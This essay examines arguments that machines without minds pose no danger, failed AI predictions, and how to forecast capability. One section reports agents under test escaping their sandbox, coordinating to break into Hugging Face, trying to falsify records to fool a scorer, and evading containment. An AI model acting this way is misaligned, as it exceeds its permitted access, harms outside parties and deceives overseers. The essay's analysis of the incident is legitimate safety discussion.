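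Mathematicians also build theories, with new definitions that make many later proofs possible. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor at Imperial College, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relied on structures that people had built. Her point is fair, but human proofs rely on earlier structures too, and this proof may contain useful new ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect mathematicians to spend time explaining its "new ideas". In a September statement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that ideas from AI would never fully come alive unless trained mathematicians developed them and made them part of mathematics. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said after the proof's release that no human yet fully understood it. It is therefore too early to know whether Claude found a new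 theory or a very long route through existing ones.

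## Searle's argument that machines without consciousness pose no danger

In 2014 John Searle argued that people need not fear computers, because computers lack consciousness. He wrote in "What Your Computer Can't Know", a review for The New York Review of Books, that there was no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us "all by themselves". One of the books he reviewed was *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of this danger.

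### From pocket calculators to superintelligence

According to The Hedgehog Review (2014), Searle held that the computation done by machines is like money, which exists only because people treat certain things as money, and unlike mountains, which exist whatever anyone thinks of them. A person adding 2 and 2 is computing whether or not anyone else thinks so, but a pocket calculator only passes through electrical states that people interpret as addition. Preston discusses an older version of this argument, in which Searle held that something is a symbol only relative to a person who interprets it. That claim goes further than his Chinese room argument, in which he granted that computers manipulate symbols and denied only that they understand them.

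The argument about danger then runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer's intelligence and goals exist only in the minds of the people who interpret it.
2. Real motivation requires consciousness, which computers lack.
3. A machine without real motivation can't set out to destroy us.
4. So the only danger comes from people who use machines to do harm.

Searle said it was easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill everyone they see. He denied only that the machines would start the killing themselves. Levine writes in a sympathetic summary, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, that computers are no more likely to rise up against us than tables and chairs.

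The first step does little to support Searle's conclusion. Money depends on people's attitudes, but people can still go hungry without it. Searle also accepted that the electrical states inside a computer are real whatever anyone thinks. If those states control a valve, the valve will open whether or not anyone regards them as a computation.

Searle allowed that someone might build a conscious artificial brain from different materials, but said it would have to produce consciousness and not just simulate it. He compared it to an artificial heart, which has to pump blood, whereas a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017), a blog post, treats the argument about computation as a semantic quibble but takes seriously the question of how much biochemistry a brain needs.

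The comparison with hearts works badly for actions that a computer can carry out directly. A simulated heart moves no blood, but a simulated chess player makes real moves, and a program that simulates a hacker can send real commands. Ned O'Gorman asked in The Hedgehog Review whether an artificial heart can skip a beat in terror. Presumably it can't, but patients need it only to pump blood. A machine's danger comes from its ability to choose effective actions, and Searle did not show that this ability requires consciousness.

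### Why the concession about chess matters

Searle accepted, for many purposes, the objection that only behaviour matters. If a computer can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, he asked, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he thought people who feared a "maliciously motivated superintelligence" had to care, because without consciousness the malice would not be real.

Searle's claim is true, but only because he made malice part of the danger, and malice requires a mind. A machine may be able to kill people without one. For example, a computer that can fly an aeroplane without being conscious can also fly it into a mountain.

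Searle could reply that an autopilot that crashes has merely malfunctioned, while Bostrom was worried about machines that keep working against people and get around attempts to stop them. Humans usually persist like that because they want something. If machines without desires gave up at the first obstacle, their lack of consciousness would protect people. Searle gave no argument that they would give up, and his chess example counts against it, because Deep Blue kept finding answers to Kasparov's threats without wanting to win.

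In the same review, Searle denied that Deep Blue had literally played chess, because it was not conscious of playing. On this view it did not literally beat Kasparov either, but Kasparov still lost. Similarly, a computer could harm people just as badly without literally attacking them in Searle's sense.

### The replies of Hibbard and MIRI

Searle wrote that if a machine's inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger comes from the behaviour. Hibbard gave several examples that involve no malice. A machine that acts to gain human approval might change people so that they approve of more. People who use powerful machines to compete might become careless about the risks.

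The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, replied at greater length in 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, which compares a dangerous machine to an invasive species that can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. The reply also cites a 2012 case in which faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Bostrom had written in his book that whether a machine had "true intentionality" seemed irrelevant to his concerns, but Searle did not mention this passage.

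These examples show that harm doesn't require malice, but not that a superintelligent machine would do harm. Knight Capital's software did nothing to stop people from switching it off. MIRI also quotes a stronger objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". A machine could be extremely good at achieving goals without having any goal that involves ruling or harming anyone. Unlike Searle's argument, this one doesn't depend on consciousness. MIRI responds with Bostrom's argument that the same intermediate steps can be useful for very different goals. A machine built only to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers, and none if someone switched it off.

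MIRI conceded that planning as well as humans do might require consciousness. Unconscious machines might then be safe because they would be incompetent. But that would be a claim about capability, like the earlier claims about chess and Go, and Searle's remarks about chess and aeroplanes suggest he would not have relied on it.

### Floridi's agency without intelligence

In a letter to The New York Review of Books about the review, Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything. He called them "no cleverer than a toaster", but said that they outperform people at more and more tasks, largely because people have adapted the world to suit these systems.

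In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, an editorial on ChatGPT, Floridi (2023) wrote, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." Unlike a sea wave, which affects the world but can't learn, a language model can improve its behaviour through training, although in Floridi's view it understands nothing. The abstract of his Moritz College of Law lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, adds that such systems can have serious consequences without understanding or intention.

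Floridi agrees with Searle that machines have no intentions, but doesn't conclude that they are harmless. He also shares Searle's doubts about superintelligence, and wrote in 2023 that language models were "not a step towards any sci-fi AI". He called them brittle and gave a mistake about family relationships as an example of what to expect from a mechanism that understands nothing. But if machines can succeed at tasks without understanding them, their lack of understanding is a poor reason to expect such mistakes to continue.

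Searle said computers have no agency, while Floridi says they have a new kind. Part of this disagreement is about words. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has experiences or moral responsibility, while philosophers usually mean more by the word. Wong (2025) complains that many writers, including Floridi, assume that artificial systems can act. MIRI uses words like "goal" and "belief" as shorthand for how a system behaves, and anyone who objects can replace them with a longer description of that behavior.

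### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can attack vulnerable software. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not one of their assigned targets.

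OpenAI then gave access to two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they succeeded in running code on Hugging Face's servers.

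Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use could not be exploited, but they tried to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out the answers, but thought the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to fool.

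OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get ExploitGym solutions from Hugging Face, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. The company later described a different aim, but the break-in was equally harmful either way.

In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the agents' belief that the group's research would be useful and their general inclination to help "peers". *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes one agent that refused to take part and called the activity malicious.

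The agents divided up the work and kept trying new approaches for days, and Hugging Face had to defend itself whether or not the agents wanted anything. Searle's argument would show that machines without consciousness are safe only if a lack of real motivation prevented this kind of persistence.

The incident doesn't fit the simplest version of MIRI's argument either. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have done this.

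The incident also isn't evidence of malice. Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The incident doesn't establish an intention in Searle's sense either. He could say that when an agent writes "unethical", it produces a symbol that only its readers understand. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for speculating about the frustration the agents "felt" and describing the end of a run as a "death". She sees no evidence that they had emotions or grasped what death is. OpenAI attributed the incident to extreme persistence and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

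Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They could not question the main model involved, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but this is her personal judgement, and the report doesn't test it.

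A break-in at one company shows that machines do not need conscious motives to pursue a harmful course of action that nobody chose for them. It does not refute Searle's conclusion, which was about machines that kill everyone.

### Blaming the people who ran the test

Several sceptics answered that the fault lay with OpenAI. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* that talk of a model "going rogue" shifts the blame from the company to the model. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that such language could obstruct the inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general.

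They have evidence for this. Olson writes that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving each other notes during training in May and had found a way onto the internet by the end of that month.

Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI's Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) makes the strongest accusation. Citing an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the conservative website reports that engineers saw a model exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. It concludes that AI "remains a tool". This account is second-hand, and METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. Townhall also plays down the number of agents by describing them as one model run 1,200 times. But OpenAI had launched agents based on several models,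 and 1,200 copies of one model could do just as much damage.

These critics may well be right about who was responsible, but that doesn't make the machines safe. OpenAI is to blame for removing safeguards only if people could expect harm from agents without them. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objects to the panic about the incident and says the agents "were not properly restricted". Nobody has to restrict tables and chairs, so Levine's comparison fails even on the sceptics' account.

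Levine made an exception for people who misuse computers. But misuse normally means using a tool for a bad purpose, and OpenAI's purpose was to measure what its models could do. If "misuse" also covers every failure to anticipate what a machine will do, any harm a machine causes counts as human misuse, because people built the machine, and no disaster could disprove the claim that machines are safe.

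Sceptics could argue instead that competent engineers can keep such systems under control. Eric Brandwine, an Amazon vice president, told SC Media that the incident was less about models going rogue than about the controls around them. But he wanted strong controls because a goal-seeking system will take any path to its objective, "including paths you never intended". This is close to MIRI's view. Whether the controls will be good enough is an engineering question, and the evidence so far is discouraging. OpenAI took the compromised software offline and rebuilt it in early July, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

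Better containment would also leave the cause of the behaviour in place. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's planned changes would remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

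## How the mistaken predictions went wrong

All the critics in this table thought that machines lacked something, and most of them concluded that this limited what machines could do. The last column shows how many years passed before a machine did what the critic seemed to rule out.

| Critic | Said to be missing | Predicted limit | Outcome | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Knowledge of the world | No program could choose the right "pen" | GPT-3 handled similar sentences, 2020 | 60 |
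| Dreyfus, 1965 | "Zeroing in" | No significant progress in chess on digital computers | Deep Blue beat Kasparov, 1997 | 32 |
| Fotland and Hut, 1997 | Playing "smart like a person" | Go out of reach, perhaps for a century | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | 19 |
| Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | Commonsense reasoning | Statistical methods unlikely to resolve hard pronouns | A language model scored 90%, 2019 | 7 |
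| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A link from words to the world | No pure language model could add three and five | GPT-3 did, 2020 | Under 1 |
| Vitor, 2022 | A world model | Image generators would still mix up complex prompts in 2025 | GPT-4o got them right, 2025 | 3 |
| LeCun, 2024 | A way to stop errors building up | Long answers almost certain to go wrong | GPT-5 did sums of over 2,000 steps, 2025 | 1 |
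| Marcus and others, from 2020 | A world model | Invented facts and silly mistakes would continue | They do, at very different rates | Open |
| Penrose, 1989 | Conscious insight | Computers could not see certain truths that people can | The 2026 Riemann proof doesn't test this | Open |
| Searle, 2014 | Consciousness, and so real motives | Superintelligent machines would not attack people by themselves | The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle this | Open |

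The more recent predictions failed faster, which may partly reflect faster progress. But a prediction from 2020 that had failed by 2026 took at most six years to fail, and any recent predictions that will take thirty years to fail aren't counted yet.

### The recurring faults

Some critics assumed that a machine would have to do a task the way people do it, as Fotland did when he said a Go program must play like a person. Others judged a whole system by a description of one of its parts, as when they said a model can't plan because it writes one token at a time. Bender and Koller mistook a current failure for a permanent one when they treated GPT-2's arithmetic errors as a limit on every pure language model.

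Critics can also define the missing property so that nothing could test for it, as Jefferson did when he asked for a sonnet written from felt emotion. A claim about such a property predicts nothing, so it can't produce a false prediction. The problem arises after a prediction has failed, when a critic replaces the testable claim with an untestable one without acknowledging the failure. Bar-Hillel and Levesque deserve some credit for saying which sentences would be hard for machines, since we know they were wrong only because they did so.

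### Why people keep making them

A critic who gives up a failed prediction can usually keep the belief behind it. Hofstadter decided that chess didn't require thought after all, then said that music required a soul. Each revision may be reasonable, but the old claim's failure isn't held against the new one, even though the same kind of reasoning produced both. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that this can become a "god of the gaps" philosophy that defines human achievement by a shrinking list of things AI can't yet do. It adds that we are used to people being unreliable, memorizing by rote and sometimes succeeding by luck, but judge AI much more harshly for the same behaviour.

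People may also have a personal motive for looking for differences between themselves and AI. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes experiments on this by the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. They listed 20 human attributes, including ten that AI shares, such as using logic and recognizing faces, and ten they considered distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

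Santoro and Monin then had about 800 people read an article, either about the AI revolution or about trees, and rate how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. According to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the two psychologists ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants before ChatGPT made language models famous.

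Santoro and Monin called their result the "AI effect", but it is only half of what people usually mean by that term. They had also expected readers to downgrade logic and the other attributes that humans share with machines, as people downgraded chess after Deep Blue won, but readers didn't. They asked what makes us human, not what counts as intelligence or what machines will do next. So the experiments suggest why people become more interested in what machines lack, but they don't show that this interest produces bad forecasts.

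The same thing seems to happen when people judge art. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that participants who had first rated an AI-made sculpture judged a human-made one more heavily on criteria that apply less to AI. Reviewers on Artnet and people in Reddit's art forums also shifted towards such criteria after ChatGPT came out, though the art world may have changed in other ways over the same period.

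### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system meets a task's standard of success, from competence, which is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and one who knows the material can fail from nerves. Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study language models watch for good performance without competence but usually overlook the possibility that a competent model performed badly.

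They call this mistake "auxiliary oversight", and describe several incidental reasons why a model may fail:

- The test may demand something extra. Hu and Frank (2024) asked models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was the better sentence. The models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and just checked which sentence the model considered more probable.
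- The model may not get enough computation. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars to make small lamps, and who needs larger jars because something is too big. With only a few internal steps it favoured "jars" as the missing word, but with more steps it favoured "glow sticks".
- Another process may interfere. A small network learned a general method for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. It still did badly on new sums until later training removed the answers it had memorized.

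Comparisons between models and people can be unfair when only the people get help with the task. In a 2022 study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Millière and Rathkopf also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a model's success because its method differs from people's. They argue that competence depends on whether the method is general. A model that has learned a method for any sum is competent at addition, even if no person adds that way, whereas one that has memorized a huge table of sums isn't, because it can't do a sum that is missing from the table. The chauvinist makes the same assumption as Fotland, but after the machine has succeeded.

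The idea of competence "under ideal conditions" can be abused, however. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that models which solved letter puzzles in the normal alphabet did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. They may be right, but a user without the tool still gets the wrong answer. If a model's defenders can always name another incidental cause for its failures, its competence becomes as hard to test as the feelings behind Jefferson's sonnet. To settle such a dispute, researchers can remove the supposed obstacle and see whether the model succeeds, as they did with the glow sticks. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend examining the model's internal workings.

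The distinction is useful for forecasting because incidental failures can disappear very quickly, as language models' failures at long sums did once the models could write out their reasoning. Anyone who had taken the earlier low scores on those sums as a measure of what the models could do would have been badly surprised.

### The mimicry trap

Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that much scepticism about AI repeats an older mistake. People who make this mistake have already decided that some kind of being can't have a certain ability. When the being behaves as if it had the ability, they keep their belief by redescribing the behaviour as imitation or instinct. Each step can be reasonable, but people are in the trap when they would redescribe any evidence this way.

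Gilestro would find out whether sceptics are in the trap by asking them what a system would have to do before they stopped calling its behaviour mimicry. They must name, in advance, a test that someone could run and that would count as evidence of intelligence if a person or an animal passed it. Chollet's grid puzzles come close to meeting these conditions, but Jefferson's demand for felt emotion does not.

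Gilestro's main comparison is with research on animals. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for refusing to accept, whatever the evidence, that animals have human-like mental abilities. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and use one tool to fetch another. Gilestro says sceptics attributed such feats to instinct, then conditioning, then a narrow adaptation, and that most researchers took decades to accept that crows reason about causes. In a 2017 experiment, bumblebees watched a demonstrator move a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one they had seen moved, so they were not simply copying.

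The comparison with animals has two weaknesses. First, De Waal's argument is about related species, and language models are not related to us. He argued that if "two related species act similarly under similar circumstances", the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. Second, language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so we would expect them to sound human whether or not anything human-like happens inside them. Crows did not learn from human writing, so imitating people was never a likely explanation of their tool use.

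These weaknesses matter a lot for judging whether a model has a mind like ours, but much less for judging what it can do. We can test a model the way the researchers tested the bees, by changing the situation and seeing whether it adapts.

People have sometimes been right to deny animals' abilities. In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when his questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reacting to tiny movements that people made as he reached the right number. Pfungst denied that Hans was doing arithmetic, and his explanation predicted when the horse would fail.

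Gilestro accepts scepticism of this kind, but in his paper he is sometimes too quick to see a double standard. He criticizes a 2025 study in which six language models rated the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while non-experts did no better than chance, yet the study called the models' success an "illusion of knowledge". Gilestro is right that this is an odd way to describe the better performer. But it could still matter how the models arrived at their ratings. If they had merely absorbed the reputations of well-known outlets, they might do badly on a new one.

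We also can't use his question to predict which forecasts will fail. Bar-Hillel chose in advance a test that any child could pass, so he avoided the trap, but he was still wrong about what programs could do.

### Optimists failed too

This table lists famous failures, which is the best objection to drawing lessons from it. Someone who doubted in 1965 that computers would be translating novels by 1975 was right, but people rarely quote such predictions. Also, a single counterexample refutes a prediction that machines will "never" do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. Readers discussed this problem in the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, a post about Dreyfus. Any list of settled "never" predictions will therefore contain only failures, however good the sceptics' judgement was.

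Confident optimists have also been wrong, in Herbert Simon's day and since. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hospitals now use AI to help read scans, but they still need radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55 per cent since Hinton's remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

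In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla did not start carrying passengers in robotaxis until June 2025, in a small service in Austin with an employee in each car. Any prediction that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong. Tesla's competitor Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities.

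Like the sceptics, Hinton went from a claim about one ability to a claim about a whole job without checking whether the first supported the second. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Harper made the same mistake in the other direction when he went from what language models don't understand to what effects they won't have on employment.

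### What studies of past predictions found

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but this was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

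Armstrong then divided the predictions by who made them. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54 per cent of predictions gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. The data are very sparse, but they suggest the choice of experts matters. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, last updated in 2015, argues that the recorded predictions are a biased sample, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and people are more likely to publish a prediction if the date is near. Failed optimistic forecasts may therefore be over-represented for much the same reason as failed sceptical ones.

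Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where leading researchers planned the new field of AI. They conclude that the proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time, but it turned out to be wildly inaccurate. Dreyfus, who had no training in AI, did much better. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and saw that the ambiguity of ordinary language would cause great difficulty. According to *AI prediction case study 2*, his main error was making his predictions too extreme, because he failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods.

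One reader of that post was not impressed by Dreyfus's success, because they thought he had answered "never" to everything that wasn't trivially possible. If three-quarters of items belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" will be right 75 per cent of the time without having learned anything. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given correct reasons, which such a program can't do.

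### What a fair count would need

A fair count would include every prediction from a fixed set of sources, regardless of how famous the predictions later became. It would cover optimists as well as sceptics, and would not treat one person's repeated statements as independent evidence. Each prediction would need a deadline, because a claim that something will never happen can otherwise be proved wrong but not right. The count should also record the size of each error, so that a prediction that missed by one year doesn't look as bad as one that missed by fifty.

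Someone other than the forecaster would have to score the predictions. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions, the predictions were surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate. The forecasters should also have to beat a simple rule, such as "nothing will change in the next five years", which will often be right about any particular task.

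The most useful comparison would be between people who had different reasons for doubting that computers could do the same task. Some people doubted that computers would soon win at Go because computers don't think, and others because the search was too large and nobody had a good evaluation function. If the first group did worse across many tasks, that would be evidence against forecasting from claims about minds. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, so the cases in the table show how such forecasts can go wrong, but not how often they do.

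## Forecasting capability without deciding whether machines have minds

Even without a fair count of past predictions, a forecaster can ask whether accepting a claim about a machine's mind would change what she expects the machine to do. Several well-known writers have said it wouldn't, at least if the claim is about consciousness.

### Submarines and chess programs

The best-known statement of this view is Dijkstra's remark in *The threats to computing science* (1984) that the question of whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". A submarine crosses the ocean whichever verb we use, and we need to know about its engines to predict how long the crossing will take.

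Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made the remark while complaining that the founders of computing had confused everyone about what the subject was. Later in the lecture he attacked the "dogma" that machines can do whatever people do, only better and cheaper. He was not expressing optimism about computers, and someone can think the question about minds is irrelevant and still expect little from machines.

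Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone, so a machine could meet his definition whether or not it is conscious. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group*, he counts an intellect as superintelligent if its "cognitive performance" is far better than that of people in almost every field.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines analysing a program and finding that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to win. Russell says that being told the program will also be conscious would not change his prediction at all, because "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

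David Chalmers has spent much of his career on consciousness, but he sets it aside in *The Singularity* (2010) when he examines the argument that machines more intelligent than people will design machines more intelligent still. Searle and Block would say that a machine could copy all our behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees with them about machines that also copy the brain's internal organization, but he avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence purely by what a system does or would do. He argues that machines with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

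Nobody can tell from this definition when such machines will arrive. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100. His reason was an engineering one, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

### A test of relevance

We can state Russell's point more exactly. Let C be a capability, such as passing a particular exam by a particular date. Let M be a claim about the machine's mind, and let E be all the evidence we have about how the machine behaves and how it works inside. Then M matters to the forecast only if

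P(C | M, E) ≠ P(C | E)

The left side is the probability of C for someone who has the evidence and also knows that M is true. The right side is the probability for someone who has only the evidence.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model has scored 95 per cent on a published set of school mathematics problems, which it may have seen in training. C is that it will get at least 90 per cent on a new set. M is that it has functional understanding of such problems, rather than a stock of memorized patterns. Suppose we think M is as likely as not, and that the model has an 80 per cent chance of passing if M is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Then

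P(C | E) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Learning that M is true would raise our forecast from 50 to 80 per cent, so M matters a great deal.

Now suppose we change the names and numbers in the published problems and add some irrelevant details. We think a model with functional understanding has a 90 per cent chance of coping with these changes, and a model without it has a 10 per cent chance. The model copes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of M rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. If the altered problems tell us about the new set only through M, the forecast is now

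P(C | E) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Learning for certain that M is true would now raise the forecast only from 74 to 80 per cent, because the evidence already contains most of what we could learn about the exam from M.

Consciousness is different. Suppose M is the claim that the model has experiences. If we already know how the program works and how it has scored, we have no obvious reason to expect a better exam result if it is conscious than if it isn't. Both sides of the test are then 74 per cent, so no argument about machine consciousness, however good, should change the forecast.

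Knowing that a machine is conscious might help us forecast its capability when we have little other evidence. If we knew nothing else about the machine, we might guess that it resembled a brain and expect it to be more capable. Once we can examine the machine itself, we no longer need to guess from its consciousness.

Searle's argument that no program understands anything just by running doesn't change a forecast either. It applies equally to GPT-2 and any model from 2026, so we can't use it to predict which will do better on an exam.

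### Looking for understanding inside a model

The irrelevance view works well for consciousness but not for functional understanding. Forecasts are usually about tasks a model hasn't been tested on, so predicting its performance from past scores requires some idea of how it produces its answers.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for evidence of understanding in research on the internal workings of neural networks. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and divide it into three kinds. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it represents facts about the world and keeps track of changes, and principled understanding if it replaces memorized facts with a rule that produces them.

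Their main example of the first kind comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a pattern of activity in the model, called a feature, that appeared when text in any of several languages named or described the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the model was given a picture of it. The feature was strongest only when the bridge was present, so it was not just a feature for bridges or San Francisco. The researchers then set it to ten times its normal maximum. The model usually said it had no physical form when asked, but with this change it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affected what the model wrote, and did not merely accompany mentions of the bridge.

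Beckmann and Queloz illustrate the second kind of understanding with a network trained on Othello moves. A move in Othello can flip several of the opponent's discs at once, so the list of earlier moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. The researchers who trained the network left every game with a certain opening move out of one version of the training data, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. The network still made legal moves in those games. Someone who thought it had memorized sequences should have predicted failure, so the claim that it understood the game, in the sense of keeping track of the board, led to the correct forecast about unseen cases.

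Researchers were at first less sure how the network stored the board. A simple test for "black" and "white" discs did badly, though a more complicated one identified what was on each square with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and the simple test worked almost perfectly.

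A sceptic might object that finding a board inside a network doesn't show that the network represents it. A meteorologist can find jet streams in a climate model even if none of the model's variables stands for one, and nobody thinks the climate model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello network stores the board in a simple form and uses it to choose moves. A forecaster can leave this dispute unsettled as long as she knows that changing the internal board predictably changes the moves, which both teams of researchers found.

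Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the same model uses sophisticated mechanisms alongside crude ones, such as memorized text and shallow correlations. Finding that a model tracks the board in Othello therefore doesn't show that it tracks who owes what in a long contract. A forecaster has to ask which mechanism the model uses for the task she cares about, and researchers can seldom answer that completely for the largest models.

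Consciousness would also belong in a forecast if it did something that nothing else could do. Penrose made such a claim about mathematical insight. Some scientific theories give consciousness a function too. On the global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. If a task requires this kind of sharing, a machine without it will fail. But engineers can look for the sharing itself and measure what happens when they remove it, so they don't need to decide whether experience accompanies it. Nobody has yet named a task that conscious beings can do and convincingly shown that no unconscious mechanism could do it as well.

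### The 2026 dispute in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that it does. The replies show how easily people can mistake a disagreement about words for one about what machines can do.

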